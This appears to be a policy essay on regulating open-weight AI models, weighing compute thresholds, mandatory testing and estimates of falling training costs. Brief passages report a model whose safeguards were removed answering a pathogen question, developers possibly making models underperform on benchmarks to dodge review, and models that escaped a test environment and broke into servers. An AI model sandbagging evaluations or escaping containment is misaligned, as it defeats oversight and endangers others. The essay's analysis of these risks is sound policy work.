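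A covered developer would test whether its models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, cause a loss of control, or automate research that could make those risks worse. It would publish the results, issue a risk report every six months, and regularly give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models.

Anthropic says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offers lawmakers options for designing one. A government agency could act if a developer skipped its tests, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model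 already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

This process suits closed models better than open ones. A developer would publish its main safety document when it deployed the model, and the agency would work largely from such documents. If the agency found a problem a week later, the company could still restrict access to a closed model, but it could not recall published weights. The rules for developers treat both kinds of release the same, so a legislature that wanted to apply them to open weights would have to add a review before publication.

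The size test is also odd for open weights. Revenue roughly indicates how many people use a company's models if it sells access, but a company that gives its weights away might have millions of users and little income. A developer could spend $200 million training a model at 10^26 FLOP, publish it, and remain outside the framework because its revenue and research budget were too small. Exempting small companies spares them paperwork, but it does not make their models less dangerous.

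Anthropic published a statement on open weights by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thought open weights could carry more risk than closed models, for much the same reasons that supporters of a ban give.

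He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing, he thought, should determine whether an open model was riskier and whether its developer could reduce the risk. He also disagreed with an open letter in which technology companies claimed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a model might quickly help someone make a virus that would take years to defend against.

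Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies that publish theirs, and Amodei acknowledged that people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of its proposals closely, such as who would set the tests, but it isn't evidence that the argument for testing is wrong. The June framework would also burden Anthropic itself.

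### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would choose models for testing by their benchmark scores rather than by compute. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored highly enough on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update perhaps every three months. Models below that level, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

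At first, developers would voluntarily give the body their models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, and the board would include open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

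For decisions about publication, a threshold based on benchmark scores is in some ways better than one based on compute. The model already exists, so the regulator can measure its capabilities and catch models that reach a high level with little compute. The review also happens before release, when it can still prevent harm. However, someone has to run the benchmarks on every model that might qualify, and a developer who wanted to avoid the review could try to make a model score badly. This would be risky for an open-weight developer, since anyone could download the model and rerun the benchmarks, but the weights would already be public by then.

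A regulator could require any developer whose training compute exceeds a threshold to run capability benchmarks under supervision, and then require longer safety tests only for the models that score high. Heim and Koessler suggest a similar combination, using compute for the initial selection and capability tests to identify the most capable models.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff for a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A high threshold addresses part of this problem, because a developer that can pay for a 10^26 FLOP run can probably afford to evaluate the resulting model. A high threshold doesn't help if the companies that fund the standards body write tests that suit closed models.

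### Whether a duty to test amounts to a ban

Many critics think a testing requirement can't work for open weights. As MacCarthy describes their argument, anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so testers learn little about the version a criminal would use if they test with the safeguards in place. If they instead assume the safeguards are gone, a capable model might pass as a closed product but fail as an open one, and its developer couldn't add a safeguard that would change the result. As models improved, more of them would fail, until a law that only required testing kept all the best models closed.

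As an example of the danger, MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This is good evidence that safeguards can be removed, but much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because it doesn't show whether the instructions were correct or would have helped someone who already had access to a library.

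MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or training another model on their outputs, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is weak, because the company that runs a closed model can still refuse harmful fine-tuning requests and close accounts.

A better reply is to test the model as a criminal would use it. The testers remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task, and then measure how much it helps. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers trained a version to do as well as it could at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the level the company treated as high risk. If a model passes a test like this, removing its safeguards doesn't matter much.

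Under such a test, the duty is in effect a ban only for models that would be dangerous in the hands of a determined stranger, a far smaller group than the models above a compute threshold. GPT-3.5, which one of Gladstone's example tiers would have kept closed, would pass easily. A developer whose model fails can try to pass by training a new version without the dangerous material, or by using a method such as the modular training that Amodei mentions, if that proves reliable. *Beyond the Binary* adds the option of sharing a model with a limited group when full publication would be too risky.

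Critics are right that if every frontier model becomes dangerous once someone removes its safeguards, none will pass, and the testing rule will have the same effect on those models as the compute ban. Even then, testing would allow the release of less capable, harmless models that a ban would block. Testing would also let a regulator change its decision about a particular model, for instance after vaccines or software fixes had made its abilities less dangerous.

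A regulator might also approve a model because an equally capable one was already public. The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about this. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which might exclude help that people can already get from an open-weight model. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can find it outside a foundation model (the bill's term for a general-purpose model). Developers would want to know which reading applied before paying for a training run.

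Vague rules are a more immediate threat to open weights than strict tests. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. A developer that faces large penalties and doesn't know what counts as passing may withhold even a harmless model. Fenwick feared that uncertainty over SB 1047 would discourage releases in a similar way. To avoid this, a law would have to specify which abilities disqualify a model, how much effort testers should put into removing its safeguards, and how long they may take to decide.

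## The case against compute or cost limits on publication

Withholding a model prevents harm only if people can't do the same damage with something else. Opponents of a release limit point out that a model's training compute and cost don't show what alternatives people have. They also think that published weights do a lot of good, including for safety, and that any threshold a legislature picks will soon be out of date.

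### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Suppose a model can help criminals break into hospital computers. If no public model can do this, publishing the weights might lead to 100 extra break-ins a year. If criminals have been able to download an equally good model for six months, publishing this one might add only two, by criminals who find it easier to run than the other. The model and its training compute are the same in both cases, but the marginal risk is fifty times higher in the first.

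A fixed compute limit can't reflect this difference, because a model's training compute stays the same while its marginal risk falls as others publish equal or better models. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped Meta from publishing Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when few open models came close to it. It would also stop a developer from publishing an identical model today, although anyone can now download Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was the world's most powerful open-weight model in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026). A cost limit has the same problem, and whether a model exceeds it also depends on the price of renting chips. Under a limit of $70 million, a developer could publish a model like Llama 3.1 405B if chips rented for $2 an hour but not if they rented for $2.95.

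The formula from the case for a ban can take marginal risk into account. Let a be the share of the harm H that publication adds, the rest being harm that people would do anyway with other models, and let b be the share of the benefit B that it adds. Withholding the model is then the better choice when

p > bB / (bB + aH).

If publishing a dangerous model would do a thousand times as much harm as publishing a safe one would do good, and no other model is available, withholding is better once the chance of danger exceeds about one in a thousand. If an equal model is already public, so publication adds only a hundredth of the harm but all of the benefit, the chance needed to justify withholding rises to one in eleven. But if the existing model also supplies 99% of the benefit, that chance falls back to about one in a thousand.

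Opponents therefore need a reason to think that an existing model reduces the extra harm from a new release more than it reduces the extra benefit. One plausible reason is that a criminal needs only one adequate model, while other users benefit from having several because prices fall and they can choose models that suit different languages and jobs. Both reductions are hard to measure, though, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk from open models as unclear.

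The argument that releasing a model's weights adds little risk beyond what existing models already pose does not apply to the first developer to publish a dangerous new capability. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, accepts this in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He thinks that the risks of open weights have been exaggerated so far, but that publishing a model that was alone at the frontier would be seriously risky.

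### The NTIA's advice to monitor

The 2023 executive order that set the American reporting threshold also asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, collected 332 public comments and published its findings as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

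- Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than keeping them private would.
- The risk is greater than that from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
- The risk goes beyond that from models whose weights are already public.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped more with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, since these weapons also require materials, equipment and skill. For hacking, it found the marginal risk unclear and thought help with phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) might be the most significant part in the near term.

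NTIA concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In the *Recommendations* chapter of its report, it advised the government to monitor open models and prepare to act, partly because a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified.

To monitor each risk, officials would choose warning signs, a level at which to consider acting, and possible responses. The abilities of closed models are a useful warning sign because open models tend to acquire them later. NTIA calls this lag the "policymaking runway". If tests showed that a closed model had become dangerous, the government would have that long to decide whether to restrict open ones.

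NTIA thought restrictions would be justified if the marginal risks of publishing a model's weights substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The government might then let the public use the model only through its developer's servers or, in an extreme case, not at all. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before any such step, and noted that restrictions would work much better if other countries agreed.

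NTIA did see a use for compute as a rough first step in choosing which models to examine, a position close to Heim and Koessler's. But it warned that any numerical measure may become outdated, citing Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. This is a good argument against counting parameters, but it doesn't work well against compute thresholds because the two models used similar amounts of training compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

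The advice to wait has held up less well. NTIA assessed the models of mid-2024, and phishing is no longer the most worrying way models can help hackers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and used unpatched software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

NTIA also admitted that evidence of a danger might appear only after a model had been released. Monitoring is a reasonable answer only if someone does it, and NTIA said the government lacked the capacity. Developers have not made up for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most met none.

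### The July 2026 letter

Two years after NTIA's study, the US government was considering action against Chinese open models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a White House adviser accused the company of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

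On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026, Nvidia's copy). They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train one, and protect customers from depending on a single supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose banning open weights and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

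The letter doesn't mention compute thresholds or mandatory testing, so a company could sign it and still support either as a way of choosing which models to examine. The word "premature" also allows for restrictions later. The letter is strong evidence that the industry opposes a ban on open weights, but it provides little evidence of the industry's views on any milder rule.

The original signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), however, reported 32 signatories on the day of the letter, including OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270, and Microsoft's copy of the letter lists Google, Amazon and SpaceX among them. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims about safety.

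Many signatories make money from open weights:

| Commercial interest | Among the first 25 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| sells chips | Nvidia | AMD, Intel, Groq |
| hosts models or runs them for customers | Microsoft, Hugging Face | Amazon, Baseten, Fireworks AI, Together AI |
| publishes weights of its own | Meta, Mistral | Google, OpenAI |

Open models could increase the use of AI worldwide and so raise chip sales, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune. Hosting companies can also sell access to a model without paying to train it. For example, Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI all offered Kimi K3 on the day it became available, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

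Closed developers have the opposite interest. The Next Web noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all gain if the government blocked Chinese open models, and Stout thinks a ban would give a few American companies legal protection from competition. But some companies release both kinds of model. OpenAI and Google sell closed models and publish smaller open ones, while Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, released its first closed model in April 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The letter also did not commit its signatories to publishing anything.

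### Whether openness favours defenders

The letter's main safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as good. Open weights also let an organisation detect threats without sending sensitive data to another company. NTIA gives the example of Security-BERT, a threat detector built from an open model. Stout thinks cheap local models may be the only affordable way to provide phishing detection and similar protection on billions of devices, since few of their owners will pay $200 a month for a leading closed model.

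Lambert adds that restrictions could leave American defenders worse off than their attackers. The best American closed models have guardrails that limit their use for cybersecurity, while an attacker abroad could still use a Chinese open model to look for weaknesses in American systems.

This is a good argument for giving defenders access to strong models, but defenders don't always need published weights. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* mentions that Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A company that keeps its weights private can let software makers use the model first, giving them time to fix the flaws it finds. Publication gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, but it also reaches many defenders the company would not have thought to invite, such as a small hospital's IT department.

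Amodei's counterexample is a virus that someone could make quickly with a model's help but that would take years to defend against. In Anthropic's statement, he adds that the attacker might need only widely available materials, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines, to show how slow the defence would be. A software company can send a fix to every customer within hours at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through trials, and then factories have to make billions of doses and health workers have to give them. A better model might greatly speed up vaccine design but do little for the later steps.

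The example refutes the idea that wide access always favours defenders. It doesn't show that any existing model favours attackers in biology, and Amodei wants tests to settle that question. An attacker also has to do physical work, and if that work remains difficult, the model's advice will matter less. But training compute doesn't indicate whether a model favours attackers or defenders. A limit would treat a model that is good at finding software flaws the same as one that is good at virology, even if the first mainly helped defenders and the second mainly helped attackers.

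Opponents of a limit often prefer to intervene closer to the harm. NTIA suggests better phishing filters, and restrictions on physical materials where a model could help someone make a weapon. Restricting materials would fail in Amodei's scenario, where they are already easy to get. Stout wants companies that sell access to models to watch for abuse. This might work better than expected for large open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 35 H100 chips just to hold even at one byte each, so most users will go through a hosting company. A criminal who rents the chips directly and installs the model privately would avoid this monitoring.

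### Competition and research

Open weights put pressure on the prices of closed models, which is good for customers but may slow progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that open models reduce investment in frontier AI. Lambert agrees that open models will lower closed developers' profits and make it harder for those companies to raise money. He welcomes this because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves less power with a few companies. People who want a ban because they fear rapid progress would have to weigh this possible slowdown against the danger of misuse.

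NTIA found that open weights let universities, non-profits and individuals take part in safety research, for example by studying why watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-written text) fail. A developer could instead give researchers access to private weights, but it would then choose who could examine its product.

How much research a limit would prevent depends on where it is set. Researchers would keep access to every model below the limit and every model already published. A limit near the top of the current range would deny them only the newest systems, though the safety of those systems matters most. A limit at 10^24 FLOP would stop them from getting new models of a kind they have used for years.

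### Moving development out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may move risks elsewhere without reducing them. Few countries can train a leading model. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and the United States has about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to have advanced AI under their own control. Gomes expects countries that lose this option to depend more on foreign companies, turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, or use unauthorised tools.

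The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither involved a ban on publishing weights. Download figures are more relevant. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a recent year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. If American companies stopped publishing, users could switch to Chinese models, whose developers American regulators can't supervise.

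Gomes's alternative, building controls into AI chips, also relies on compute thresholds. Training runs above one threshold would leave a signed record. Models above a higher threshold, at about the level of the current frontier, could run only on approved installations that prevent copying. Gomes says these rules would not restrict how anyone deploys a model. But for the largest models, they would come close to the ban Gomes criticises, because weights that nobody can copy freely are not open in the usual sense.

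### Ball's objection to thresholds

Ball made a separate objection to compute thresholds in 2024, before he joined OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers, so legislators have to raise it. But developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so a higher threshold lets increasingly capable models through. He cites GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on some important benchmarks.

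NTIA noticed the same conflict. Cheaper training is a reason to cover fewer models, because nobody can enforce a rule against a very large number of developers. More efficient training is a reason to cover more, because it makes a model of the same size more dangerous. A legislature can't fix both problems by changing one threshold. Chip rents have risen over the past year, which has probably eased the first problem for now, but it doesn't affect the second.

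New methods can also make a threshold outdated suddenly. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, gave better answers when they had more time to reason, so a developer could improve performance without a larger training run. Ball thought California's SB 1047 would probably not have covered the first two o1 models, although it was meant for the next generation of frontier systems. He concluded that the bill was becoming outdated before it could become law. California's later law, SB 53, also leaves out the compute used to run the finished model.

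Ball's other example is decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one training run over several data centres. He considered a rule that would make data centres check the identity of any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model. A developer could avoid the check by splitting the run into three or four parts, each below the threshold. Ball acknowledged that splitting a run was technically difficult and might never work across different companies' facilities.

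This part of the objection is much weaker against a limit on publication. A publication rule would count the total compute wherever the chips were, and releasing the model would draw attention to the developer. Anyone who downloaded the weights could count the parameters, though the developer might still lie about the number of training tokens.

Ball accepts that a compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify the models that the four largest companies will train over the next couple of years. That period is long enough for a regulator that uses compute to choose models for testing, provided it revises the threshold often. A permanent ban on publication would need a threshold that remains suitable for much longer.

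## How fast the cost of reproducing a model falls

The faster training gets cheaper, the sooner a compute threshold stops being useful and the less time a government gains by keeping a model's weights private. Training gets cheaper because researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation, and because chip makers sell more computation per dollar. Hardware improves slowly and fairly steadily, while algorithmic efficiency improves much faster. Published estimates of the algorithmic gains range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and across that range the time gained by keeping weights private can fall from more than two years to nine months.

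### A formula for the delay

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as converting money into computation, at a rate that depends on hardware, and computation into performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms. If both rates improve steadily, one can easily calculate how long the cost of reproducing a model will take to fall to a given level.

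Suppose a capability costs C₀ to train today. Let a be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year, so that if a is 3, developers need a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two. Let h be the yearly improvement in the amount of computation a dollar buys. After t years the capability costs

C₀ / (ah)^t.

A developer with a budget of B (here a sum of money, not the benefit in the earlier formulas) can afford it after

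t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(ah) years.

A final training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A group with $5 million can afford to reproduce the model once that cost has fallen 28-fold. If h is 1.3 and a is 3, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, so the wait is ln(28)/ln(3.9), or about 2.4 years. The table gives the wait for other budgets and rates, with h at 1.3 throughout.

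| Budget | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| $5 million | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| $500,000 | 4.1 years | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| $50,000 | 5.8 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

Each tenfold cut in the budget adds a fixed delay, about 1.7 years if a is 3 and six months if a is 60. A more expensive original also increases the delay. A $500 million run, the cost of the largest ones in early 2026, could be reproduced for $5 million after 3.4 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.1 years at the fastest.

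A release limit's effect depends most on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish, because everyone else can then download that developer's model. If a company with $50 million wants to publish an equal model, the formula gives a delay of at most nine months. A rival with $140 million wouldn't have to wait for prices to fall, and only a lack of chips or know-how would delay it.

### Hardware

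Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on the graphics chips used for AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which makes h about 1.4. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5 a year for computing hardware over six decades. The example's value of 1.3 is slightly more cautious. Recent improvement has been slower than any of these values, since H100 rental prices have risen over the past year.

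The choice of h matters much less than the choice of a. If a is 3, raising h from 1 to 1.5 shortens the $5 million group's wait from 3.0 years to 2.2. If a is 60, the same change shortens the wait by less than a month.

Two cases in Pilz and colleagues give a rough check on the product ah. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Both rates are close to the slowest case in the table, but they predate the recent improvements in how developers train models to reason.

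### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had scored on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They began with a scaling law, in which a model's prediction error L falls as its number of parameters N and training tokens D grow. Then they let each parameter and token count for more as methods improved:

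L = P / (N·e^(uy))^α + Q / (D·e^(vy))^β

Here y is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. All the constants come from the fit to the 231 models. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add and a is e^(u+v).

Their central result is that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This makes *a* about 2.7, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Bengio and colleagues give a similar range, 2 to 6. The estimate covers only the first and largest stage of training, so it excludes improvements in fine-tuning and reasoning.

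The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Recalculating it with updated data widened the confidence interval to between 1.5 and 64, a range that includes nearly every other estimate. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that the method treats all developers as equally efficient at any one date, and argued that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and harder tests. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score near the maximum, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's position on this scale, S, depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its methods, b:

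S = k ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of improvement in methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

This result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The first generation alone gives a factor of 5 a year, the second 4, and Llama 3.1 20. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because extra compute seemed to help those models less, and the calculation attributes the rest of their progress to better methods. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to exclude it.

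The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's proposed agreement. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through their compute and release dates. The slope of the line gives an estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls.

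For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, a weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold fall per year, and the median slope gives a 16-fold fall. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Barnett's range of 3 to 60 combines the first and last of these with *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 paper and the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Ho reviews the evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy", and guesses a factor of 10 a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

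### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because each of Scher's lines is based on a small number of models. The slopes range from about 2 a year at one level of the index to 30,000 a year at another. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less estimated compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week, so the line overstates how fast they improved. One reader suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, explained the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. But leaving out the steepest level brings the average down to about 25, so the median is the safer estimate.

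The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem in an earlier study of image recognition. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new ones seem to add little. For a hard target, old methods might need an enormous amount of compute, and new ones get nearly all the credit.

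More fundamentally, the estimates measure different things. Scher estimates how cheaply anyone can match an existing capability by any means, including training on a stronger model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude models trained that way. The exclusion could matter a great deal. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's ability using 3% of the compute. The lower estimates therefore better reflect the cost of independent reproduction, while Scher's better reflect the cost for someone who can also buy access to the original or download a similar model.

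Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show that the result can vary greatly with the definition, even within one set of data. They compared the compute and exam scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold in just under two years, or roughly 3-fold a year. But the smallest model from a major developer to reach a fairly low score needed 50 times less compute than the first to do so. When they included smaller developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Spread over the whole period from January 2023, when a model first reached that score, these reductions come to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

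The 8,000-fold figure compares the first model to reach the score with the most efficient one since. This comparison is reasonable for estimating when the first outsider will succeed, because one success may be enough, but it is a poor guide to what a typical group can do. A small model can also reach a low exam score by specialising in the exam, and benchmarks in general may overstate progress because developers train for the tests that everyone reports.

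Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures: the halving time of about eight months, Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year, and an estimate of 3-fold a year from the prices of open models. The last figure is for the cost of running models, which can fall without training getting any cheaper.

### Gains that depend on scale

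All these estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without particular methods and comparing the compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the methods cut compute by less than half. Together, the tested methods cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Adding published estimates for untested methods still gave a factor of less than 100, whereas the trend in the 2024 paper implies a gain of about 22,000 over roughly a decade.

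Two changes that save more compute at larger scales explain most of the difference. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage at once and underlie today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that early Transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. The second change was to train smaller models on more text, after DeepMind showed with Chinchilla that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little. This reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7.

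All the other changes together gave a 2.6-fold saving. The total saving between 2012 and 2023 was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total saving over the same period might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is less than the gain from better chips.

Costs may therefore fall more slowly for small developers than the averages suggest. In a hypothetical example, a new method cuts the compute needed for a model that used to take 10^26 FLOP by a factor of 100, but cuts it by only a factor of 10 for one that used to take 10^23. A developer with 10^24 FLOP can now build a model that used to take 10^26, while a developer with 10^22 FLOP can build only one that used to take 10^23, so the gap between them has widened.

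A group with $5 million isn't small in this sense. At $2 per chip-hour, it can buy about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 300 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their total. The slower rate is a bigger problem for universities and hobbyists, and it makes the bottom rows of the table above too optimistic.

More generally, an outsider copying a current model can't gain again from discoveries its developer already uses, such as Transformers and better ways to balance model size and data. For example, Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as developers build larger models, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers is fixed at twofold.

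If future progress came only from small improvements like those that added up to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, a would be about 1.09, and the group with $5 million would wait nine and a half years. This is surely too pessimistic. It leaves out better data and later stages of training, and the 7.5-fold shared gain that Mertens and colleagues measured came after Transformers had become standard. But it shows that rapid progress in the past doesn't guarantee that methods will keep improving at the same rate.

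The experiments are weak evidence about the largest models, because none of the Transformers had more than 29 million parameters and the main figures are extrapolated to far larger training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% in each direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The finding that savings depend on scale is therefore more reliable than the total of 3,360.

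*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines an earlier version of this result with three other estimates: the 2024 figure for language models, one for image recognition and one for the cost of running models. The combined rate is about 2.5 a year. The next table shows what each estimate implies for the group with $5 million, again with h at 1.3.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range | Wait for a $5 million group |
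|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | none given | 3.3 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 2.8 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.7 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Scher's own best guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1 year |

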